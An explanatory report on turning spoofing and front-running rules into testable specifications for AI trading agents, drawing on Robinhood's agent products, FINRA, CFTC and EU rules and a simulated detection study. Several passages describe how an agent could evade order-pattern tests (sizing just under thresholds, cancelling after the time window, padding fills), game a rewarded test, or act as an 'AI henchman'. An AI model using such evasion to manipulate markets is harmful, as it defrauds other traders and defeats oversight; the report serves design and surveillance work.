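# Market-Conduct Rules as Behavioral Specifications for AI Trading Agents

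## AI trading agents and the idea of using market law as a specification

Market-conduct rules are the part of securities and futures law that governs how people trade. They forbid spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them before execution, usually to give a false picture of supply or demand) and front-running (trading on knowledge of another party's coming order before that order executes). They also require brokers to seek the most favorable terms reasonably available for a customer's order, a duty known as best execution. Legislators and regulators wrote these rules for human traders and their firms. In 2026 retail customers began using AI trading agents, which are systems, usually built on a language model, that decide on and place orders without a person approving each one. Anyone who builds, hosts or supervises such an agent needs a description of correct behavior for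 training and auditing it, and the existing rules are an obvious candidate.

### Orders and the order book

Most of these rules concern a handful of operations on an order book, the list of waiting buy and sell orders for one instrument, sorted by price. Suppose the book for one stock looks like this:

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 100 |
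| Buy | $10.00 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 400 |

Every line consists of limit orders, which are offers to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better. They wait in the book until another order fills them or the trader cancels them. A market order names a quantity but no price, and trades immediately against the best orders waiting. A market order to buy 250 shares takes the 100 at $10.02 and then 150 of those at $10.03. Each of these trades is a fill. The buyer pays an average of $10.026 a share, and the cheapest remaining offer is now 150 shares at $10.03.

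In another example that starts from the original book, a trader enters a limit order to buy 300 shares at $10.01. Nobody is offering to sell that low, so the order waits as the best bid. Someone then sends a market order to sell 100 shares, which fills a third of the trader's order, and the trader cancels the other 200. The book is back where it started. In between, everyone watching saw buyers for 500 shares at $10.00 or better, up from 200, and some of those watching may have acted on that. The record includes the order, the partial fill, the cancellation and their times, but not the reason for the cancellation, and much of market-conduct law depends on that reason.

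An exchange runs the order book and matches the orders. Customers normally can't reach an exchange directly, so they give their orders to a broker, who chooses where to send them. A market maker keeps both buy and sell orders in the book, for example offering to buy at $10.00 and sell at $10.02. It earns the two-cent difference when both orders fill and loses money when it buys just before the price drops. Market makers also pay some brokers for the chance to fill retail customers' orders. The Information noted that these orders could be harder to profit from if they come from agents that react to news faster than people, and more attractive if they come from agents with predictable strategies.

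### What a language-model trading agent does

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. It becomes a trading agent when a program connects its output to tools, which are functions on a broker's server that return data or carry out orders. *Trading with your agent*, a help page from the US retail broker Robinhood, lists the tools its customers' agents can use, so one order can be traced from start to finish. Suppose a customer has told the agent to buy $100 of a certain stock whenever its price falls 2% or more in a day.

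1. The model receives the customer's instruction, a description of each available tool and the results of any earlier tool calls, all as text.
2. It returns a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, in this case `get_equity_quotes` with the stock's symbol. The surrounding program passes the request to the broker's server and adds the answer to the model's text: the stock closed at $20.00 yesterday and trades at $19.50 now.
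3. The model works out that the fall is 2.5%, calls `get_portfolio` to check that the account has the cash, and can call `review_equity_order`, which simulates the order and returns warnings.
4. It calls `place_equity_order`. If the customer has asked the agent to act without approval, no person needs to see the order first.
5. Later it can look up the order's status and, if the order is still open, call `cancel_equity_order`.

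Of these tools, only those for placing and canceling orders change anything in the market. The trader in the 300-share episode above needed only those two actions, so an agent with these tools can produce the kind of record that spoofing rules are about. The model may also write a reasoning trace, the text it produces while working out what to do. The broker necessarily receives the tool calls, but the trace may stay with the company that runs the model.

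An older trading algorithm could also have carried out the 2% instruction. A programmer would have written the condition and the action in a few lines of code, and a compliance officer could have read them and known what the program would do on any given day. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* also suggests very different instructions, such as asking the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Nobody has written a rule for this, so the model supplies the selection criteria, order sizes and timing, all of which may change from one day to the next. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert of FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees US brokers, treats this as the defining feature of AI agents, which he describes as acting "without predefined rules or logic programming". He includes trade execution among the uses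 that brokers are starting to explore.

Reading the code was a large part of how firms controlled the older programs. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that financial firms' procedures for vetting models assume a static, well-specified algorithm that someone validates once, and that language-model trading systems break this assumption, partly by learning continuously. The point about learning seems overstated for an agent like the one above, whose underlying model usually stays fixed between releases. But the text the model reads changes from one order to the next, which is enough to make a one-time check inadequate. (Some older programs also learned their strategies from profit instead of having people write them by hand, with results that matter later.) If nobody can work out the agent's rule from its code, somebody has to state the rule separately and test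 the agent against it.

### Robinhood's agents

The product behind those tools is the clearest case so far of trading agents available to the general public. Robinhood (2026) launched it on May 27, 2026, in a test version limited to stocks. Customers connect an agent from another company, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to Robinhood's server through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI systems to outside services. The agent trades from a dedicated account and can spend only the money the customer puts there, but it can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Customers get a notification whenever the agent trades, can watch its activity and its profit or loss in the app, and can disconnect it with one tap.

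These controls limit how much an agent can lose or help the customer notice a problem, but none describes how the agent should behave toward the rest of the market. Robinhood's disclosures also state that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders, though a broker may not be able to disclaim that much. Robinhood promises in the same announcement that support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, so at least some of the records needed for an audit exist, even though nobody has committed to doing one.

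Options trading followed soon after the launch, and Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reported the rollout of crypto trading. On September 29 Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which run inside its own app and need no outside connection. The customer names the agent, picks a model from a menu and sets limits. The customer must approve each trade by default, but can switch this requirement off. Robinhood said a feature called Loops, coming soon, will turn a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent carries out around the clock. It said the agents were also coming soon, to eligible US customers, but *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access starting that week.

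By then more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, but a tool call can be a price lookup rather than an order. The average was about 200 calls per account per day, and presumably most of those were lookups.

For a specification, the move into the app probably matters more than the growth. When a customer uses their own agent, Robinhood can check only what reaches its server, but when Robinhood hosts the agent, it chooses which models to offer and can presumably write their standing instructions, which could include rules of conduct.

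### Taking the specification from law

A behavioral specification is a written statement of how a system must act, precise enough to train the system and to test whether it complied. "Trade prudently" is too vague, but "Never spend more than $500 on one stock in a day" qualifies because a developer can build training situations that give the agent a reason to exceed the limit, and an auditor can add up the purchases. AI companies already publish long documents with a similar aim for their general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's model spec and Anthropic's constitution. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) points out that model specs already include an instruction to comply with applicable law. That instruction covers spoofing in principle, but the model must still work out, in the middle of a task, which law applies and what it requires for the order at hand,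 and an auditor has little to test. This report examines a proposal to spell out the instruction using the detailed rules that regulators and courts have already developed for traders.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed general argument for this approach. It argues that AI agents should be loyal to their principals (the people they act for) only within the law, and should refuse illegal actions even under instruction. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law when doing so serves the principal and seems likely to go unpunished. If a customer told an agent to push down the price of a thinly traded stock before buying it, a henchman would estimate the chance that anyone would notice, while a law-following agent would decline and perhaps offer to buy patiently with limit orders.

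O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect AI agents to follow the law by default. Developers can't yet reliably make an agent do what its principal intends, so an honest customer's agent may still break the law. And an agent that did follow its principal's intentions perfectly would follow a manipulator's intentions too. Agents therefore need some further constraint, and the main alternative to law is a set of values that the developer picks. In the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues argue that law is the better choice because democratic institutions enact it, it comes from a small set of recognized sources, its prohibitions tend to be clearer than moral ones, and there are established ways to settle disputes about what it means.

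Market-conduct rules do well on clarity and on settling disputes, since enforcement cases turn on particular orders at particular times. They do less well on democratic origin, because exchanges and bodies like FINRA write many of them, under a regulator's oversight but at some distance from any legislature. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and they are unsure when such a requirement is justified elsewhere. They also care more about the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law than about niche areas, and much of the law on handling orders is very niche. The case for using it as a specification therefore has to rest largely on features of trading itself, above all that the rules are detailed and that every order leaves a record.

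O'Keefe and colleagues also propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, as "legal actors" that have duties but no rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically examines the legal foundations of this idea. A specification doesn't depend on it because, as Kolt and colleagues observe, a developer can design a system to follow the rules that would apply to a human in its place, whether or not those rules apply to the system. The customer, the broker and the developer keep whatever liability they already have.

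The main objection to using market law as a specification is that law sets only a minimum, and one written for people. Kolt and colleagues accept that it is a minimum, calling legal alignment a lower bound that is "necessary, but not sufficient". A trading agent could obey every rule on manipulation and still lose all of its customer's money on bad trades. Roberts raises the possibility that agents could confer and move into or out of an asset together. Even without conferring, thousands of agents built on the same few models might sell the same stock on the same morning, and each order could be lawful.

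The second half of the objection is a more serious problem for using market law as a specification. Many conduct rules depend on intent, a concept that Kolt and colleagues warn may not suit AI systems. People also obey partly because they fear prison and disgrace. An agent has no such fear, so the wording of the rule has to secure the compliance that the penalty used to encourage. Participants in the workshop also worried that automatic compliance resembles perfect enforcement, under which a rule can apply in situations its drafters never meant it to cover. This worry is especially relevant to trading, because market makers cancel orders all day as prices move, and an agent that refused ever to produce a suspicious-looking cancellation would be useless as a market maker. O'Keefe and colleagues allow some flexibility here because they are open to agents taking some legal risk.

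These are good reasons against copying the rulebook wholesale into a specification. They are weaker against using particular rules, because the rules differ a lot in how much they depend on human minds and human enforcement. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Can someone decide from records whether the agent complied? A daily spending limit needs only the list of fills. Whether a customer got the best terms reasonably available also depends on what other venues were offering at that moment, which the broker may or may not have stored.
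2. Does the rule depend on a hidden state of mind? The trader who canceled 200 shares at $10.01 may have changed plans or may never have wanted the full 300. The order record is identical in both cases, and only one of them is spoofing.
3. Whom does the rule bind? Spoofing rules apply to anyone who trades, while best execution is a broker's duty to its customer. An agent that a customer connects from outside and an agent that a broker runs for its customers may therefore need different specifications, even if the same model sits inside both.
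4. Can an agent satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose? Suppose a specification forbids canceling more than 90% of one's orders. An agent could place nine large orders that it means to cancel and one tiny order that it lets fill, and stay exactly within the limit. Training makes this more pressing, because an agent rewarded for passing a test may learn whatever passes it.

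## Turning spoofing rules into conditions on orders

The trader who briefly bid for 300 shares at $10.01 left a complete record, but the record isn't enough to determine whether the bid was spoofing. How much this matters for a specification depends on the wording of the rule. US futures law, the rulebook for US stockbrokers and EU law prohibit roughly the same behavior in quite different terms. Some terms describe conduct, meaning the orders a trader placed, filled and canceled, while others describe the effect on the market or the trader's purpose. Terms about conduct can be turned into tests on orders fairly directly. Terms about effect require market data and some judgment, and terms about purpose mostly can't be turned into tests.

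### The US futures statute

Congress banned spoofing on US futures and swaps markets in 2010, through section 4c(a)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act. The text, which Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024) reproduces, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or ...". Everyone who uses limit orders bids or offers, and the definition doesn't require any effect on the market, so only the intent makes the conduct an offense. Read literally, the definition doesn't even require a cancellation. A trader who means to cancel an offer but reacts too slowly and ends up selling has still offered with the prohibited intent. A test based on cancellations would miss that trader and flag many honest traders who cancel orders.

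*Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) sets out how the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, interprets the ban. Recklessness is not enough to violate it. A trader who cancels as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is not spoofing, but a partial fill is no automatic defense, and a single instance can be a violation. The CFTC distinguishes spoofing from legitimate trading by looking at the market context and the person's pattern of trading, including how their orders fill. Its four examples of spoofing are placing or canceling orders to overload an exchange's quotation system, to delay other people's trades, to give a false appearance of depth, or to move the price artificially. Though they sound more concrete than the statute, these examples still depend on the trader's purpose, because placing and canceling orders are ordinary acts.

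Congress also banned "violating" bids and offers, for example by buying above the lowest available offer. This rule, two clauses before the spoofing ban, is easier to check. The CFTC proposed to treat violations as an offense regardless of the trader's intent, so an auditor would need only the price paid and the best price available.

Trading firms worried that the spoofing ban would catch them too. The Futures Industry Association told the CFTC that, without a requirement of manipulative intent, many legitimate practices were "objectively indistinguishable" from the prohibited ones. Its example was a trader who enters a larger order than necessary to be sure of covering a hedge, then cancels the rest once the hedge is complete. That trader plans from the start to cancel part of the order. Other commenters wanted to exempt any order that others could have traded against, however briefly.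 An auditor could have checked that easily, but the exemption would have left the ban with nothing to prohibit, because a false order in a public book can be traded against for as long as it rests there. The CFTC declined to require manipulative intent and kept intent to cancel as the test. Its example of a violation is a trader who means to cancel the entire order, so over-ordering for a hedge probably falls outside the ban.

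### FINRA's list of facts

For stocks, FINRA wrote down a pattern. Supplementary Material .03 to FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations* prohibits brokers from engaging in or facilitating disruptive quoting, and its Type 1 is a "frequent pattern" in which these facts are present:

1. A party enters multiple limit orders on one side of the market at various prices.
2. The level of supply and demand for the security then changes.
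3. The party enters one or more orders on the opposite side, and they execute.
4. The party cancels the original orders.

Traders call this layering because the false orders sit in layers at successive prices. The rule lists conduct (entering, executing and canceling orders) and an effect (the change in supply and demand), but not purpose. In the notice announcing the rule, FINRA confirmed that the rule has no "express intent element" and that the sequence of events doesn't affect whether it applies.

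In Type 2, a party narrows the gap between the best bid and the best offer, then trades with those who match its price. Suppose a stock has a best bid of $10.00 and a best offer of $10.05. A party bids $10.02 for 100 shares, other buyers raise their bids to match, and the party sells them 500 shares at $10.02, two cents a share more than the old bid. This rule, too, refers only to events. But an auditor has to know which buyers arrived after the party's bid, and an exchange can see that more easily than a broker.

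The rule binds brokers, but the word "facilitate" extends it to agents that customers connect from outside. FINRA introduced the rule together with a fast procedure for ordering a broker to stop the activity, or to stop giving market access to a client who engages in it. FINRA said that ordinary cases can take up to several years and that it expected to use the fast procedure only in extreme circumstances. A broker that hosts thousands of agents therefore has a reason to look for this pattern in all of them.

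The list has gaps as a test. FINRA doesn't specify how many orders or price levels are enough, how soon the cancellation must follow, or how often is "frequent". The condition about supply and demand is also ambiguous. Entering a sell order adds to the visible supply, so the condition is either always true or requires evidence that other traders reacted.

### The EU's effect standard

The EU rule is Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, adopted as *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. In the consolidated text (European Union, 2024), manipulation includes placing an order, or any other behavior, that gives or is likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. This definition places almost no limit on the type of conduct and depends mainly on its effect. Purpose matters as part of a defense, which requires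 the trader to establish both legitimate reasons and conformity with a market practice that the regulator has accepted. Article 12 also specifically covers orders and cancellations by trading algorithms, including ones that make it harder for others to identify genuine orders.

Under a standard based on effects, nobody has to decide whether an AI agent is capable of intent, though it's arguable how far the word "false" makes the agent's purpose relevant again. An offer to sell 40 lots is a true signal of supply if the trader is willing to sell 40 lots and a false one otherwise, but it moves the price by the same amount either way. The word "genuine" raises the same problem. A regulator can avoid some of this problem by asking what a typical observer would conclude from the orders, but that observer would conclude the same thing from honest orders.

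The regulation also lists indicators to consider when examining suspicious trading. They include orders placed close together in time that cause a price change that later reverses, and orders that change the visible best prices or the visible order book and are then removed before they execute. These indicators are almost formulas, but they contain no numbers, and the European Union warned that they do not necessarily amount to manipulation by themselves.

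*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) breaks the indicators down into named practices. Its entry for layering and spoofing describes multiple or large orders on one side of the book, often away from the best price, which a trader submits "in order to execute a trade" on the other side. Once that trade is done, the trader removes the "orders with no intention to be executed". This detailed definition therefore depends again on the trader's purpose. Other entries come closer to describing conduct alone. One describes a trader who enters large orders a few minutes before an auction sets the price and cancels them seconds before the exchange freezes the book.

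The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2026) updated this list, partly because of algorithmic trading. Supervisors and firms should now consider manipulation over periods shorter or longer than a day, and significant changes in volume as well as price. The amendment takes effect on August 5, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Delegated regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ*. In a text from the Council of the EU, the layering entry is reworded but the same in substance.

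| Text | Conduct | Effect | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity Exchange Act, 4c(a)(5)(C) | Bidding or offering | None | Intent to cancel before execution |
| FINRA 5210.03, Type 1 | Orders at several prices, a trade on the other side, cancellation, repeated often | Supply and demand change | None |
| EU Article 12(1)(a) | Placing an order, or any other behavior | False or misleading signals, actual or likely | Legitimate reasons, as part of a defense |
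| EU entry for layering and spoofing | Multiple or large orders, a trade on the other side, removal | None | To trade on the other side, with no intention to execute the first orders |

### Four order-pattern tests

An order-pattern test is a condition that a program can compute from the order record, using facts such as size, timing, fills and cancellations. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, define four of them for a simulated exchange on which they test controls for trading agents. Three of the four tests start from the same situation, in which an account cancels a resting order after trading on the opposite side of the book. The canceled order qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

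- It rested in the book when it arrived, instead of trading at once.
- The account got a fill on the opposite side after submitting the order and before canceling it.
- The account canceled it within 180 seconds of submitting it.
- Less than 10% of it had filled by then.

In the tests, a tick is the smallest price change allowed, and typical depth is the median quantity waiting at the best bid and the best offer, excluding the account's own orders.

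| Pattern | Condition for an alert |
|---|---|
| Large single order | One qualifying order is at least 3 times typical depth and at most 3 ticks from the best price on its side |
| Several price levels | Qualifying orders on one side, around the same fill, sit at 3 or more different prices |
| Combined size | Two or more qualifying orders within 3 ticks of the best price have unfilled quantities that add up to at least 3 times typical depth |
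| Self-match | The same account is both buyer and seller in a trade |

The combined-size test is there because splitting an order defeats the large-order test. Six orders of 10 lots at the same price, where typical depth is 10, are each far below the limit of 30 and occupy only one price level. Together they are 60 lots, twice the limit. (A lot is the standard unit of trading, which will be 100 shares here.)

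The test for several price levels most closely resembles FINRA's Type 1, although Nandi and colleagues call the resemblance only partial. Unlike Type 1, the test has a time limit and doesn't require repetition or a change in supply and demand. The test also has no size requirement, so three orders of one lot each can trigger it, which is harsh on market makers who quote at several prices.

Self-matching means trading with oneself and is distinct from spoofing. Regulators worry about it because it adds to the reported volume without changing who owns anything. An agent can do it by accident, for example by offering to sell at $50.02, changing its view of the stock and then bidding $50.03 without canceling the offer. The test for self-matching is exact because a single fill decides it, but FINRA generally treats unintentional self-trades as genuine transactions. It still requires brokers to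 have procedures to prevent a pattern of them from one algorithm or from related ones. Self-matches were the only alerts that language models set off when Nandi and colleagues gave them ordinary trading tasks.

Nandi and colleagues state that the multiples, ratios and windows in these tests are experimental choices, not regulatory thresholds, and none of the three legal texts contains a number that could replace them. The tests also cover only one account and one instrument, whereas FINRA's rule extends to people acting together and to patterns across several venues. Running the tests requires a record of the best prices and quantities at the moment of each order, in addition to the agent's own orders.

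### The 40-lot order

Suppose a stock has a best bid of $50.00 and a best offer of $50.01, with 10 lots waiting at each price and another 10 at the next price on either side. The tick is one cent. An agent then leaves this record:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Enters an order to sell 40 lots at $50.02 |
| 10:00:03 | Enters an order to buy 2 lots at $50.00 |
| 10:00:12 | The buy order fills |
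| 10:00:20 | Cancels the 40-lot order, none of which has filled |

The large-order test raises an alert. The order was for 40 lots, above the limit of 30, which is three times the typical depth of 10. It sat one tick from the best offer, within the limit of three. The purchase came between the order and its cancellation, the order lasted 20 seconds against a limit of 180, and none of it filled. The tests for several price levels and combined size do not raise alerts, because both need more than one order.

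If the agent was spoofing, its 40 lots tricked a seller into accepting a lower price. They raised the visible supply at the two best selling prices from 20 lots to 60, against 20 lots of demand at the two best buying prices. The seller had hoped to get $50.01, but saw the supply, expected the price to fall and sold at $50.00. The agent bought 200 shares at a cent per share less than the best offer, saving $2. The gain is so small that a manipulator would have to do this many times a day, or in larger size, to make it worthwhile.

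A market maker could leave the same record. Suppose its customers have been selling all morning and it owns 60 lots more than it wants, so it offers 40 lots and bids for only 2. The bid fills at 10:00:12. At 10:00:19 the company announces a large contract, and the shares are now worth about $50.10. The market maker cancels its offer a second later, before fast traders can buy 4,000 shares from it at eight cents below their value, and avoids a $320 loss. Buying 2 lots at $50.00 and selling them at $50.02 earns it $4, so it would need 80 such round trips to make up for one slow cancellation.

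The test raises the same alert for both. They differ in whether the trader would have let the 40 lots sell at 10:00:18, which the record doesn't show. A news feed would help a bit, since the market maker's explanation is much weaker on a morning without news. But market makers also cancel because a related stock moved, because they reached a risk limit or because the same order filled on another exchange, and a manipulator can choose busy moments. A longer record helps more. The trader's 40-lot offers were probably real if they usually fill when nothing happens, and probably weren't if 300 in a row are cancelled just after a small purchase. The CFTC means this kind of evidence by fill characteristics, and courts have inferred intent from similar patterns, as in *United States v. Coscia*.

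The three legal texts give different results for this record. Under the statute, the first trader violated the law and the market maker did not. FINRA's Type 1 covers neither, because there was only one false order, at one price, on one occasion. The EU indicator for orders that change the visible book before they are removed is present in both cases, and a supervisor would then have to decide whether the signal was misleading.

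### Why market makers cancel so much

Limiting how often an agent may cancel would be a poor substitute for these details, because market making consists largely of canceling. The European Commission does mention that a high ratio of canceled orders may illustrate layering, but a market maker can have a high ratio without layering. Suppose a market maker keeps orders at three prices on each side and replaces all six whenever the price moves. If the price moves 500 times in a day, the market maker submits 3,000 orders. If 60 of them fill, it has canceled 98%, even though anyone could have traded against each order while it was open.

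Trading on several exchanges also raises cancellation rates. A market maker with 10 lots to sell may offer them on four exchanges at once, because it doesn't know where a buyer will appear, and when one offer fills, withdraw the other three. Its cancellation rate is 75% even if it always finds a buyer. It also knows when it places each order that it will probably cancel it. Expecting to cancel is different from intending to cancel, since the market maker is willing to sell on any of the four exchanges, but a cancellation ratio can't reflect that difference.

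Nandi and colleagues tried a ratio of this kind, counting an account's submissions and cancellations for each fill. They chose a limit that flagged no more than 5% of the legitimate sessions used to set it. In new sessions, it flagged a large legitimate market maker 22 times out of 100, and four other legitimate programs once in 400. Almost all the false alerts fell on the program that updated its quotes most actively, the sort of trader that others in the market rely on.

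### Choosing thresholds

Loosening any limit in the four tests lets more manipulation through, while tightening it produces more false alerts. If the size multiple fell from 3 to 2, the tests would also flag false orders of 20 to 29 lots, along with any honest trader who offers 25 lots and changes their mind after a small purchase. If it rose to 5, the 40-lot order would pass. An agent that knows the multiple can stay just below it, whatever it is. With a multiple of 3, it can rest 29 lots repeatedly, and search programs in the same study found schedules that evaded all four tests.

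The evidence is clearest for the time window. Nandi and colleagues detected 10 of their 15 selected cases with a 120-second window and all 15 with a 180-second window. They chose the window using those same cases, so 15 out of 15 is not a fair estimate of how it would do on new ones. The wider window also produced false alerts. A legitimate market maker that replaced its quotes every 180 seconds raised an alert in 34 of 40 simulated sessions, and one that replaced them every 170 seconds did so in 39 of 40. One that replaced them every 190 seconds raised none. Under the 120-second window, none of these market makers would have triggered the tests, because their orders lasted too long to count.

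A manipulator can also exploit the window by waiting 181 seconds before canceling. This is risky because the order to sell 40 unwanted lots could be filled during those three minutes, and a longer window increases that risk. But the Commission's amendment on time spans suggests that no single window is enough, so it seems better to compute the tests over several.

False-alert rates depend heavily on which honest traders are in the sample. The same four tests raised no alerts in 500 sessions of five other legitimate programs, but some of those programs could not have triggered one. A program that only buys can never have a fill on the opposite side from its own canceled orders, and a small market maker can't reach the size limit. Nandi and colleagues warn that results from such programs reveal little about how the rules apply to traders who could trigger them.

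This suggests different limits for different agents. A retail customer's agent that is building a portfolio almost never needs a large sell order in the book while it buys the same stock, so its specification could use a multiple of 1 and lose very little. A market-making agent could not do its job under that limit. The purpose of the test also matters. A false alert from a surveillance program takes up an analyst's time, but an agent trained on the same test may learn to give up lawful trades, or to leave stale orders in the book because canceling them looks like spoofing.

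### The nearest text to a specification

FINRA's Type 1 is the closest of the three to a condition on orders, because it consists almost entirely of events in the order record and doesn't require proof of the agent's intent. A developer still has to supply the numbers. A draft for a retail agent, with some numbers borrowed from Nandi and colleagues, might prohibit the agent from resting orders at three or more prices on one side, trading on the other side, and then canceling the resting orders within 180 seconds with less than 10% filled, if it does all this more than once a day. The draft can omit the rule's ambiguous condition about supply and demand, which makes it stricter than the rule but much easier to audit.

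The draft doesn't work for a market-making agent, because a legitimate one that quotes at three prices could exceed the daily limit within minutes of the opening. Raising the limit enough to allow this would also allow real layering. Such an agent probably needs a condition on its longer record. For example, the condition could require its large orders to fill about as often as its small ones at the same distance from the best price, with an analyst reviewing the exceptions.

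The EU material is more useful as a list of what the draft leaves out: single large orders, orders withdrawn just before an auction, and floods of orders meant to slow other traders down. Its central standard, whether an order gives a misleading signal, is too open for an automatic test. The Commodity Exchange Act's rule is the hardest to test automatically, although it may be the easiest to turn into an instruction. A developer can tell an agent never to place an order it would not want filled, and an agent that reliably followed this instruction would not spoof. However, an auditor with only the order record couldn't confirm that the agent had followed it.

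## Turning front-running rules into limits on information use

Front-running rules depend more on what a trader knew than on what the trader wanted. If a broker buys a stock just before a large customer does, the purchase is usually unlawful if the broker knew about the customer's order and usually lawful otherwise. This makes the rules easier to apply to AI trading agents than the spoofing rules, because a firm can save all the text its agent receives. A specification can then limit which information the agent receives and what it may trade afterwards.

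### The rules on pending orders

FINRA's *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions* bars brokers and their staff from trading a security while they have material, non-public information about an imminent block transaction in it. A block is generally 10,000 shares or more, although a smaller order can count. The ban extends to related instruments, so a broker who knows that a customer is about to buy a block of stock can't buy options on it first. It applies to both purchases and sales, whether or not the broker profits or the customer loses money.

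The rule covers accounts the broker has an interest in, accounts the broker makes decisions for, and customers the broker has passed the information to. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Suspends Broker for Sharing Block Trade Information* describes a broker who told customers about coming block trades. The customers then placed 111 orders ahead of those trades. The broker earned $127,549 in commissions on these orders, while eleven institutional customers lost about $71,000 because they got worse prices. FINRA suspended the broker for 18 months.

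A broker doesn't have to know every detail of the block for the rule to apply. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-52*, which explains the rule, notes that the duty not to trade may begin before the customer places the order.

FINRA's *5320. Prohibition Against Trading Ahead of Customer Orders* applies to stock orders of any size. A broker that holds a customer's order without executing it immediately may not trade on the same side for its own account at a price that would satisfy the customer. The trade is allowed if the broker immediately gives the customer the same price or better for the same quantity. Suppose a broker holds an order to buy 300 shares at $10.01 or less and buys 100 shares for itself at $10.00. It must immediately fill 100 of the customer's shares at $10.00 or better. An auditor can check compliance almost entirely from order records, and what the broker knew matters mainly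 for an exception.

EU law reaches a similar result by treating a client's pending order as inside information if it is precise, not public and likely to have a significant effect on the price. The law sets no share threshold, so an order for 2,000 shares of a small company might qualify even if one for 10,000 shares of a very large company might not. The original wording covered people charged with executing orders. According to Traynor's *Listing Act Part 2 Market Abuse Changes* (2024), an amendment extends it to anyone aware of the order. Clifford Chance's *Listing Act Changes to EU Market Abuse Regulation* (2024) describes the change as a clarification, which would mean the old text already had this wider scope. The UK has kept the older wording.

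Who needs the specification depends on which rules apply. FINRA's two rules bind brokers and their staff, so they don't directly cover an agent that a customer connects from outside. Under the amended EU wording, that customer could be in breach if the agent read about a fund's pending order in a leaked message and traded on it.

### When a broker may trade first

Brokers sometimes have to trade ahead of a customer to serve that customer. Suppose a customer agrees to buy 50,000 shares from the broker at the day's average price. The broker doesn't own the shares, so it buys them during the day to hedge against a rising price. Every purchase comes before the customer's trade and relies on knowledge of it. Rule 5270 allows this because the purchases help fill the order, but the broker must have the customer's consent, minimize any harm to the customer's execution and not put its own interests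 first. The broker can infer consent if it has sent a clear disclosure and the customer doesn't object. A program can check that a consent record exists and compare the size of the broker's purchases with the size of the order. If the broker buys 60,000 shares, 10,000 of them aren't a hedge for this order.

The rule also allows trades that the broker can show are unrelated to the block, such as filling an earlier customer order in the same stock or correcting a genuine error. Because the broker must prove this, a missing record counts against it. This suggests that an agent should refuse trades by default and make exceptions only when a matching record exists.

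Both rules let one desk keep trading if an information barrier prevents it from learning about orders that another desk holds. Rule 5320 requires these barriers to be effective, and a broker that relies on them must give each one a unique identifier. BrokeAndBroker's *FINRA Stuffs Stifel's Trading Ahead Exemptions* discusses a case in which the broker Stifel relied on this exception for 18 instances of trading ahead of customers in 2014, and FINRA did not accept that its conduct qualified.

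In 2012 FINRA also considered automated systems, which it called black boxes. Such a system can act as a barrier if it handles an order where a trader can't see it. But a trader who has "the ability to access information in the system" can't use the automation to justify trading. FINRA had human traders in mind, but the test still works quite well now that the trader may be an AI agent. If an agent's tools let it look up customer orders, the firm shouldn't treat it as behind a barrier, even if it has never looked one up.

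### A procedure for restricting the agent

A specification based on these rules could use the following steps. Ordinary software around the model would carry out most of them. That software would include a gate, an automatic check that can reject an order before it reaches the market.

1. **Label the order information.** When a customer's order arrives, a program attaches a label with the security, side, size and time. Messages need labels too, because "What would it cost to buy 50,000 shares this afternoon?" reveals almost as much as an order.
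2. **Record when the agent received it.** The program logs the moment at which each labeled item enters the agent's context, meaning the text that the model reads before it produces its next output.
3. **Block other trading.** From then on, the gate rejects any order that the agent originates for another account in that security or a related instrument. Orders that other customers chose for themselves can still go through.
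4. **Check for exceptions.** The gate lets a trade through if it finds a record that justifies it, such as the customer's consent to a hedge.
5. **Lift the block.** This happens when the customer's order is complete and the trade is public, or when a person decides that the information is out of date.

The first step is probably the hardest to automate. An order has fields for its size and side, but a program has to interpret a chat message, and some customers will hint at their plans without giving a number. The third step needs a list of related instruments. Options on the stock are easy to include, but somebody has to decide whether a fund with a fifth of its money in the stock belongs on the list.

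The last step has strict timing because FINRA doesn't treat a block as public until the whole transaction is complete and reported. The restriction therefore still applies when 45,000 of 50,000 shares have filled. Brokers generally have up to 15 minutes to report corporate bond trades, and the restriction lasts until the report is out. For instruments without public reporting, the restriction ends once the order has executed and the risk has passed from the customer to the firm. Otherwise, whether information is stale depends on facts such as how much time has passed and how the market has moved. A canceled order is harder to judge because there will be no trade to report and the customer may come back the next day, so a person should probably decide whether the information is stale.

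If the full block applied to every small order, an agent that handles thousands of retail orders would soon be unable to trade any popular stock for the broker's own account. For small orders, the agent could follow Rule 5320's condition on prices instead. The full block would then apply only to orders of 10,000 shares or more and to smaller orders that are large relative to the stock's normal trading.

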